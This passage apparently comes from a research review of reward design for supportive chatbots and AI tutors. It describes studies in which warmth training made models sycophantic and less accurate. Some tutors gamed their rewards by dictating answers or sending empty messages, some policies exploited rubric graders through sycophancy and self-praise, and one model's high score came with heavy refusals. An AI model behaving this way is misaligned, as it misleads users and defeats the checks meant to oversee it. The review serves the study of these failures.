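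These studies compare behaviour, wording or ratings. None asked people how they felt after each reply and checked a predicted emotion score against their answers. Doing so would directly test a reward like RLVER's, but measuring how people feel later would still require follow-up trials.

### What warmth does to accuracy

A chatbot that makes people feel better may still mislead them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each in a warmer style while preserving its content and accuracy. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

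The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across four sets of questions. After warmth training, error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers also added personal remarks or wrong beliefs to the questions.

| What the user's message contained | Warm models' extra errors, in percentage points |
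|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions is 7.4. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives an example of such an error. A warm model asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack might reply that it is fascinating how coughing can sometimes bring relief.

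Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether any retraining would have raised error rates in the same way. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rates were still 7.0 points higher than the originals'. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

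Standard tests of knowledge and maths showed almost no loss, except in the smallest model. RLVER's good results in maths and coding therefore give little reassurance that its chatbot will be accurate with a sad user who is wrong, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The Oxford models learned by imitation, not from an emotion reward, so the effect may differ in size for RLVER. An emotion reward could do more harm, because it reinforces whatever pleases the simulated user, whereas the Oxford training replies were supposed to stay accurate.

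Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together. *EmoLLM* similarly combines the predicted effect on the user with a judge model's score for factual reliability. Such a judge can catch a false claim about heart attacks, but it is less useful when someone asks whether they were at fault in a quarrel, because it has only the user's account.

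## Rewarding what a simulated student understands

Several groups have trained language model tutors by having them teach a simulated student, testing the student, and using the result as the tutor's reward. Unlike a predicted mood, the student's answer to a maths problem can be checked against a correct one. In the earlier homework example, raters preferred the reply that gave the answer, but a test would give the guiding question a higher reward if students learned more from it. It is difficult to design a test that a simulated student cannot pass simply because the tutor told it the answer.

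### Testing the same problem again

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B as a tutor, now usually called TutorRL. Llama 3.1 8B played the student. They chose maths problems that the student could solve by itself between 1% and 60% of the time. After a conversation of up to 16 messages, the student tried the same problem several times with the whole conversation in its context.

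The easiest way for a tutor to do well on this test is to state the answer. The researchers therefore had another language model judge whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether its help was appropriate. The reward was

share of correct answers − λ if any verdict was unfavourable

The penalty λ must exceed the reward the tutor gains by stating the answer instead of giving hints. In an invented example, hints get the student to 60% correct and stating the answer gets it to 95%, so λ must be above 0.35. On a harder problem, where hints get the student only to 20% and stating the answer still gets it to 95%, λ must be above 0.75. A penalty that large also lowers the tutor's reward more whenever the judge mistakes a useful hint for the solution, so it may discourage help that a struggling student needs.

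| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's solve rate, in percentage points | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The trend is clear, but the middle rows are uneven, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also mattered. With a low penalty, the tutor often stated the solution or broke it into fragments such as "2+3=?", even when its instructions forbade this.

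Some of the 36 points came from copying, and a test on the same problem cannot show how many, so the fall from 36 points to 21 doesn't mean that the more careful tutor taught less. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that the true measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether the student can apply the topic elsewhere. They had not tried the tutor with real students.

### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

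Two of the same researchers then changed the test in *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, October 2026), which presented a training method called Eduardo. The title is a term from research on learning. It refers to the problem that a student gets stuck if the tutor helps too little, but the tutor does the work if they help too much.

Eduardo uses 8,671 pairs of maths problems. The tutor teaches the student the first problem in a pair, and the student then attempts the second as a test. The second problem has the same structure but different numbers or a different story. In one pair, the first problem is to find m² − 2m + 1, given that m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. The equation makes m² − 2m equal to 7, so the answer is 8. The second is to find r² − 5r + 10, given that r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, and the answer is 14. The student can solve this one by substituting for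 a whole expression again, but not by remembering the 8.

Llama 3.1 8B again plays the student. It has no instruction to act confused, so its mistakes are its own. For each pair, the procedure is as follows:

1. The student tries the second problem 16 times without any tutoring. The share it gets right is called *pre*.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the first problem.
3. A program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)".
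4. The student tries the second problem 16 more times, with only its own messages to refer to. The share it gets right is called *post*.

The main part of the reward is the *normalised learning gain*, the fraction of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

(post − pre) / (1 − pre)

A student whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.55 has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, for a gain of 0.25. A student who goes from 0.80 to 0.85 has the same gain, because the most they could have improved was 0.20. If the student scores lower after the conversation, the method uses the difference between the two scores instead.

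Dividing by the room for improvement also magnifies the effect of chance. One extra correct answer out of 16 adds 0.10 to the gain of a student who starts at 0.40, but 0.31 to the gain of one who starts at 0.80. This is a good reason to leave out problems that the student solves more than 75% of the time, as the researchers do when they generate the second problems.

### Pass-or-fail gates

The reward also depends on two gates, which a judge model applies to the whole conversation by majority vote.

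- *Correctness*: the tutor must not make a false statement, confirm a mistake, or leave a student's error standing at the end.
- *No handover*: the tutor must not state the answer before the student does, name the key method before the student has tried anything, or lay out the steps so that only arithmetic remains. Asking "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as naming the method.

If the conversation fails either gate, the reward is −0.2 however much the student improved. In TutorRL, by contrast, a large enough rise in the solve rate could make up for the penalty.

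Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had already tried a version with a fixed negative reward for rejected conversations. Its tutor gave away the solution only 5.3% of the time, but the student's solve rate rose by just 12.6 points. The gate worked against the test, which still rewarded giving away the solution. Under Eduardo's test, giving away the first answer brings no advantage on the second problem, so Macina and colleagues could use the same settings for four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

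Oddly, under this formula a tutor whose careful questions badly confuse the student can earn a lower reward than one who hands over the solution. A conversation that passes both gates but lowers the student's score by 0.3 earns −0.3, while handing over the solution earns −0.2.

Macina and colleagues also saw tutors exploit the test during development. Some told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's own messages, where the mask did not remove it. Others sent empty messages and were credited with the gain that the student made by thinking aloud. The correctness gate now also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates an answer for the student to repeat or makes no attempt to teach.

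### What the gain did not register

To find out what each part contributed, Macina and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter tutor with one part missing each time. The last column shows how often a separate reward model for teaching quality scored the tutor's next message above a human teacher's.

| Version of the 4B tutor | Normalised gain on the new problem | Dialogues in which it gave away the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
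|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.10 | 17% (unreliable) | 30% |
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Without a new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Two of the handover figures are unreliable because the tutors involved often used up their text allowance on private reasoning and sent the student an empty message, which cannot give anything away. This happened in 70% of the untrained tutor's turns.

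All four trained tutors produced learning gains of 0.23 to 0.25, each with a margin of error of about 0.04. But the tutor without gates gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, about twice as often as the tutor with gates. Someone who monitored only the learning gain would have concluded the two taught equally well.

The likely reason is that training never changes the student model, so it carries only the text of its own messages from the lesson to the test. If the tutor explains a step and the student writes it down, those words are about as useful on the next problem as words the student reasoned out itself. A person, by contrast, usually remembers less of a solution they copied than of one they worked out. Macina and colleagues found that the simulated student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether it constructs the answer or copies it.

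Training reinforces the dialogues that score better than others about the same problem. If telling and teaching both score about 0.24, training does not move the tutor away from telling, which language models do by default. With the gates, a dialogue that hands over the solution scores −0.2 and one that does not hand it over scores 0.24, so training discourages telling. The small tutor still gave away the solution in 31% of dialogues. Different models judged the training conversations and the final test, so the training judge might have accepted some of these dialogues.

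The gain was also a poor measure for comparing different tutors. Every competent tutor, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29. TutorRL gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues and its untrained base model did so in 93%, yet both produced gains of about 0.13. The base model's rate in the earlier study was only 29%, so the two papers' rates are not comparable. Eduardo's rule against naming the method too early probably explains much of the difference.

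Hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem still helped. When either was removed, the tutor's messages compared less well with those of human teachers in conversations with students it had not trained on. Macina and colleagues caution that they trained each version only once, at one model size, so these comparisons indicate which behaviour each part affects but do not prove that every part is necessary.

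### Teaching that pays off after the episode

The reward doesn't specify a teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's technique indicate what the test encourages. Macina and colleagues classified messages from the largest tutor (27 billion parameters) before and after training.

| What the tutor does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asks guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asks the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
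| Explains | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplies answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Encourages or affirms | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gates account for why the tutor explains less and supplies fewer answers. They do not require it to ask why a step works, and it could have avoided handing over answers by using analogies or smaller hints. But asking why gets the student to write out its reasoning, and that written reasoning is all the student can use on the test.

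The tutor stopped asking the student to work independently. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that the student can manage without them, but the benefit appears only after several problems. Each of Eduardo's episodes ends after one problem, so asking for independent work took time away from hints and earned no reward. To reward independent work, an episode would have to cover a series of problems, which would make it harder to tell which message had helped. Encouragement stayed rare because the simulated student has no confidence to lose.

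Macina and colleagues list their use of a single student model among their main limitations. A tutor can adapt to the particular mistakes of one model, and language models lack the working memory, emotions and childhood misconceptions of real learners. *PEARL* (2026) also trained a tutor on a simulated student, and tested it with three simulators. The tutor scored 11 to 15 points higher than the untrained model with each one. This makes it less likely that the tutor merely learned the habits of one simulator, but three language models may share weaknesses that people do not have.

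### Simulators trained on real learners' records

Another way to reduce the dependence on one artificial student is to imitate real ones. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on records of chess games, English essays by foreign learners, and maths exercises. One person's records are too few to train a model, so the researchers first trained a general simulator on many people's records and then adapted copies of it to individuals. For chess, the first stage used 100,000 records from 100 players on the website Lichess, and the second used 1,000 records from each of 30 players.

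They judge a simulator by its *fidelity* and its *responsiveness*. Fidelity is how well it reproduces what the student did without help. In chess, this is the share of positions in which it predicts the player's actual move. Responsiveness is how often it corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's advice, which in chess means switching to the move a chess engine ranks best.

| Chess simulator | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
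|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2, which predicts human moves from a player's rating | 0.45 | 0.27 |

In one position, three players in the test set made three different moves, and their simulators predicted all three. Maia2 predicted the same move for all three players, and GPT-5.4 got all three wrong. Maia2 cannot take advice as input, which explains its low responsiveness.

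Unlike the fidelity score, the responsiveness score does not compare the simulator with a real person. Lichess has no record of a tutor advising these players, so language models wrote the advice, and nobody knows how the players would have reacted to it. A simulator that always followed good advice would score 1.0, even if the real player would have stubbornly resisted it or not understood it. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training a tutor requires knowing whether advice moved the student towards the intended answer, and that real reactions would be expensive to collect.

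The maths results also need careful interpretation. Fidelity here is how often the simulator picks the student's actual answer from four options. StudentSim scored 0.64 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. But the students had answered 70.6% of these problems correctly, so a simulator that always chose the right answer, regardless of the student, would score about 0.71.

### A chess tutor and its ratings

Yang and colleagues then used the general chess simulator to train a tutor. The tutor comments on a real player's bad move, the simulator takes the comment as input and selects a move again, and the reward depends on how much better the engine rates the new move.

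This is once more a test on the same problem with the tutor's words in view, and telling pays. Across the individual simulators, advice that explained the mistake and supplied the correction led to the best move 99.6% of the time, compared with 76% for Socratic questions. The researchers offset this advantage by multiplying the reward by a factor for teaching style:

exp(−2 × (1 − p))

Here p is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the comment is in the preferred style, which the developers set to Socratic. A comment keeps its full reward if p is 1 and 14% of it if p is 0. So the developers decided beforehand that the tutor should ask questions, without requiring evidence from the simulated student's progress that questions teach better. A second factor reduces the reward for comments that misdescribe the board.

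Eight competitive chess players rated the resulting tutor and two others without knowing which was which.

| Tutor | Comments without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Suited to a student who likes Socratic teaching (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

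The StudentSim tutor came first on every measure, but it was the only one whose reward included the factors for style and accuracy. Its largest leads were on the two measures closest to those factors. On the general quality of guidance, where the simulated student's reaction should matter most, it was only 0.23 points ahead of the tutor trained with GPT-5.4. Training a fourth tutor with StudentSim but without the two factors would have shown how much the simulator contributed on its own.

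The ratings are an independent check on the comments, since the expert players who gave them did not know how the reward worked. The ratings don't measure learning, because the players were judging advice meant for someone else. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the comments improve anyone's chess, and leave that question to a later trial with real students.

### What happens when the help is gone

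The papers on TutorRL, Eduardo and StudentSim report no trials of the tutors with human students. Trials of other AI tutors show whether giving away answers matters for real students. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known of these, a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some students practised maths with GPT Base, which gave them GPT-4 without special safeguards. Others used GPT Tutor, which offered teacher-designed hints instead of direct solutions.

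After the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who never had access, according to a summary of the trial under its earlier title, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm. The researchers suggest that students had used GPT-4 as a crutch during practice.

Copying appears to have done teenagers considerable harm on their next test. Eduardo's simulated student could not reveal this harm because copying did not affect the language model's next test. The trial therefore supports a rule against handing over solutions. However, GPT Tutor only avoided harm, and its result is not evidence that its hints taught students more than practising alone.

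Unrestricted access to AI tools doesn't always do harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students could use AI tools, including ChatGPT, in a randomly chosen half of the sessions. All students then took tests without help.

| Average test score | Without AI | With AI allowed |
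|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| A week later | 50.0% | 53.9% |

The students knew that a test was coming and that their results affected their pay, so they had a reason to learn and not just to finish. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays in the first session, but had no such advantage a week later when they wrote without it. A reward based on the first essay would have favoured having the AI write, even though the benefit didn't last. The comparison between these groups is weak, though, because students chose how to use the tools and only 9% of AI users, probably about seven people, mainly had the work done for them.

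AI tutors have also produced gains in larger trials. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 people took a test modelled on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or nearly two questions out of 27. Human tutors raised scores by 0.58 points more than AI tutors did, a difference small enough to meet the study's criterion for equivalence. The second test came straight after the lesson, so the study did not measure what people remembered later.

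*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutoring platform with ordinary revision for GCSE science, which pupils in England usually take at 16. Pupils assigned to the platform scored 13.95 marks on average and the others 11.39, an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. But 31% of the pupils who took the first test did not take the last one, and more pupils dropped out of the comparison group than the platform group, which could have distorted the result in either direction.

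### Simulated scores against results in class

LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, has been tested in both a simulation and a classroom trial. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested it on their simulated student. It almost never gave away the solution, and it raised the student's solve rate by only 4.3 points, less than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did. They suggested that LearnLM might be too reluctant to help.

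Google and the maths platform Eedi later tried LearnLM with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that pupils who had LearnLM's support solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The trial was small and exploratory, and it may have used a different version of the model. Even so, a developer who chose tutors by the simulated solve rate would have rejected LearnLM. The trial also tested pupils on later topics, whereas Eduardo tests its simulated student only on a variant of the problem just discussed.

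Expert ratings may not identify the best AI tutor either. Northcutt and colleagues asked 51 experienced human tutors to compare lesson plans and practice problems written by the AI tutors. The human tutors preferred Anthropic's models, and their ratings clearly separated most pairs of models. Learning gains did not produce a clear ranking, and a different AI tutor led in each of the seven areas of the test. Each AI tutor had roughly 75 sessions in each half of the exam, so many of those leads could be due to chance. Ratings can rank tutors more cheaply and precisely than test results can, but the ranking may not reflect how much people learn.

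In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested a system on simulated students and then on real ones. The system chooses among 20 sets of teaching instructions for a tutor, depending on the subject. A language model scored each conversation on 14 features, such as whether the student seemed to understand. In simulation, the system averaged 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the instructions already in use. With 359 Dutch high school students, the system averaged 0.565 and the existing instructions averaged 0.569.

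After simulation, the system favoured the Feynman method, in which the student explains the topic to the tutor. After feedback from real conversations, it switched to a more supportive, step-by-step style. Chang and colleagues also examined whether higher-scoring conversations led to better results on exercises the same day, but most students never started the exercises. Those who did got 76% right after conversations with above-average scores and 70% after the others. With only 56 observations, that difference could easily be due to chance.

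## Grading the reply by written standards instead of its effects

Testing a simulated student is a way to estimate how a tutor's replies affect a learner. Developers can instead grade replies against a *rubric*, an expert-written list of what a good reply should contain and avoid. The grader can be a clinician or a language model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models this way on medical questions. It weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. In another version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, so nobody had to choose weights.

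### How a rubric becomes a score

In the simplest formula, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, the grader adds up the weights of the criteria that the reply meets and divides by the total. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also allow for undesirable features, which have negative weights:

score = (weights of desirable features present + sizes of the weights of undesirable features absent) / total size of all weights

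Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they quarrelled with their best friend after forgetting her birthday, and that they have apologised twice. They say that the only other people they know in town are at a climbing club, and that only the chatbot understands them. It replies: "That sounds really painful, and your feelings are valid. I can't replace the people in your life, so please reach out to someone you trust. What was the quarrel about?"

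A second possible reply is: "You've apologised twice, so give her a few days. Why not go to the climbing club this week?" (The replies, criteria and weights are invented.)

| Criterion | Weight | Points for the first reply | Points for the second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's feelings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Encourages contact with other people | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks about the quarrel | 2 | 2 | 0 |
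| Suggests that the chatbot can replace friends | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

The first reply gets full marks, although it would suit almost anyone who had quarrelled and it asks for something the user has already explained. Training on this score would teach the policy to sound caring without responding to what the user has said. If the developer notices, they can add a criterion worth 5 points for using what the user has said. The second reply then scores 0.73 and the first 0.67, but the policy could learn to close this gap by repeating a detail from the user's message in its stock reply.

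Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three leading models compared the trained model's medical replies with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. Training had made replies more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% went to checking whether claims were true or penalising unwanted content.

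The grader in that run was fairly accurate, but with a weaker one, the policy also learned to exploit grading errors. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the policy's newly credited criteria early in medical training and 65% by the end. Often the grader had passed a reply that met only one part of a two-part criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy and self-praise among the other ways to exploit such graders. The panel also consisted of language models, so its preferences without a rubric may not match those of patients or doctors.

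### OpenAI's standards for sensitive conversations

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the detailed guides, called taxonomies, that the company wrote to define ideal and undesired replies. The guides cover psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. If a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, for example, the model should respond to the fear without confirming the belief, and suggest people to talk to.

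More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, rated replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI says the guides help it teach the model and track the model's performance, but does not explain how it uses them in the training reward.

OpenAI measured the result in three ways. Clinicians compared over 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and earlier models. Language models graded replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The company also estimated how often replies in real use fell short of its guides.

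| Area | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Compliant replies, August and October versions of GPT-5, according to automated graders | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

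The automated results probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet reply ideally. Choosing questions that a model got wrong lowers that model's score, so an equally good model with different weaknesses would appear better. The clinicians' figures are smaller, but they compared against GPT-4o, so the columns don't measure the same change.

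Tests by others gave mixed results. The OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) describes a British test reported that November. Experts played characters such as a suicidal teenager and a person with symptoms of psychosis, and the chatbot affirmed delusions and encouraged dangerous behaviour. Media Diversity Institute's *Growing Concerns of Link between AI and Mental Health* adds that the experts also found some good advice for milder conditions, possibly because of OpenAI's changes.

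In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research organisation, published a much larger test of 77 model versions from several companies, using over 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes responded poorly to less clear-cut requests, such as role-play about suicide.

### How far clinicians agree

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How good this is depends on what share of replies they considered undesirable, which OpenAI does not report. If they considered half undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71–77% would be about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If they considered a fifth undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 71–77% would be only slightly better than chance.

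Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, measured such disagreement among three psychiatrists, who rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Real differences between replies accounted for 9% of the variation in ratings of boundaries and disclaimers, the lowest share, and 30% for active listening, the highest. A common minimum for acceptable reliability is 40%. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that dealt with suicide and hallucinations.

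These figures may be low partly because the replies were similar in quality, which makes small differences between raters matter more. On average, ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by only about half a point. But the psychiatrists disagreed widely about boundaries. One gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries because they rarely reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4.

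Whoever writes the rubric has to decide whether the reminder is necessary. A language model can then apply that decision consistently, but this doesn't mean the experts agree. Averaging their ratings would give a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought correct. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before rating, and keeping ratings from different approaches separate where agreement is poor.

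### Training on beneficial traits

OpenAI has since studied rubric-based training more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness, reading the user's real state correctly, and protecting the weaker party where power is unequal. Another, "option-preserving patience", is about considering delayed effects.

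A language model wrote each training scenario from a description of one trait and one of 12 domains, such as health, education or law. The researchers steered it towards difficult cases with competing values or uncertain facts, where neither general helpfulness nor refusal would be enough. For example, a health scenario about truthfulness might require a reply that corrects an unsupported medical claim. Each scenario had its own criteria for what a good reply should do and which failures it should avoid.

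These scenarios made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. The researchers compared the resulting model with a baseline model that received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

| | Baseline | Trained on traits |
|---|---|---|
| Score on new trait scenarios | 0.406 | 0.607 |
| Mental health support, first test | 0.385 | 0.479 |
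| Mental health support, second test | 0.463 | 0.519 |
| Avoiding problematic emotional reliance | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Refusals in the emotional reliance test | 7% | 40% |
| Refusals in everyday chat | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that were not part of its training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three losses. It improved on nine of ten health and mental health evaluations. A second model, trained without health or science scenarios, made similar gains on those topics. A third, trained only on health scenarios, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including one that tests whether a model cheats on impossible coding tasks.

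Another control used the same scenarios but rewarded the model for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the trait-trained model improved on seven. The improvement therefore came from the criteria, which is good evidence that written standards can teach something that ordinary rewards for helpfulness do not.

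Refusals explain some of the gains. In cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11. But seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. On an internal version of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the gain was 0.02.

These evaluations also grade replies, often with their own rubrics, so they can share the weaknesses of the training criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench goes to criteria that reward a reply for containing something. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the health gains were largest for factual accuracy, avoiding errors and clinically appropriate guidance, and more boilerplate would not produce those gains. In a blog post about the study, they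 write that the model was more likely to "support better user outcomes", but they did not measure user outcomes.

### What professional standards can and cannot supply

The best argument for written standards is that experts may know about effects that no one can observe during a chat. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists warned that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. A rubric can penalise that reassurance immediately, whereas a reward based on a thumbs-up or a simulated user's mood would probably favour it.

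If a rubric's score does not depend on the user's reaction, the model also gains nothing by making users more grateful or dependent, or by singling out susceptible users, as the policy in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. The model may still learn to impress the grader, but developers can study that by having a stronger grader check the same text. Outsiders can also read and dispute published standards before a model's release, and might notice a gap like the missing sycophancy tests for GPT-4o.

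However, much of what professionals know comes from treating patients in person. A psychiatrist knows the patient's history, sees their body language and can ask at the next appointment whether they followed the advice. Jafari and colleagues point out that existing clinical guidelines are for clinicians who manage care over time, and do not translate directly to rating one message from an AI. Advice to see a doctor may also be less useful to someone who came to the chatbot because they couldn't afford one.

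A measure that predicts good results for human therapists may not predict them for chatbots. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that psychologists scored a chatbot with a scale used for human therapists. The chatbot showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt its techniques to individual users. Suppose that patients of empathetic therapists recover faster, partly because those therapists listen closely and adjust the treatment. A chatbot that produces empathetic words without making the adjustments would earn the same marks for empathy but might not bring the same benefit. Its empathy scores would then not be statistically comparable to a therapist's, just as heart reactions aren't comparable between countries where they mean different things.

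Grading single replies can also miss harm that builds up across replies, as in the earlier example of repeated reassurance about a romance. OpenAI acknowledges in a later update on sensitive conversations that signs of risk can be spread across many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary ones. A rubric can cover a whole conversation, but the people writing it then need to know which patterns lead to harm.

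WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) notes that OpenAI designed its own benchmarks, and that better grades from doctors do not show whether users in crisis will seek help sooner. The same uncertainty applies to the trait-trained model, which scored perfectly for avoiding emotional reliance while refusing 40% of the time. A lonely person who is refused might call a friend, or might feel rejected and turn to another chatbot, and the test gives full marks in either case.

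## Trials that measured how users fared later

To learn whether a lonely person called a friend after a chat, researchers have to ask them later. Several trials have followed people for days or weeks, and most also recorded what people felt or thought straight after a conversation. For those that did, we can ask whether the immediate responses would have been a sound reward, meaning one that favours the version of the chatbot that leaves people better off.

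### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend people (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and shows that it is invested in them.

Kirk and colleagues controlled this trait with a *steering vector*. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one point in the model. Kirk and colleagues took pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one reserved, and adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the reserved ones more likely. They then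 multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to get five versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, the vector kept working when a user asked for a different tone.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions of the chatbot, with or without memory of earlier chats, and to emotional or political topics. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation. Those assigned emotional topics also recorded their mood before and after each conversation. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing before and after the four weeks.

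| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | +2.53 percentage points |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +11 points in the first session, +4 in the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference (+0.2) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
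| Emotional health after the month | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Social health after the month | No significant difference (+0.04 standard deviations) |

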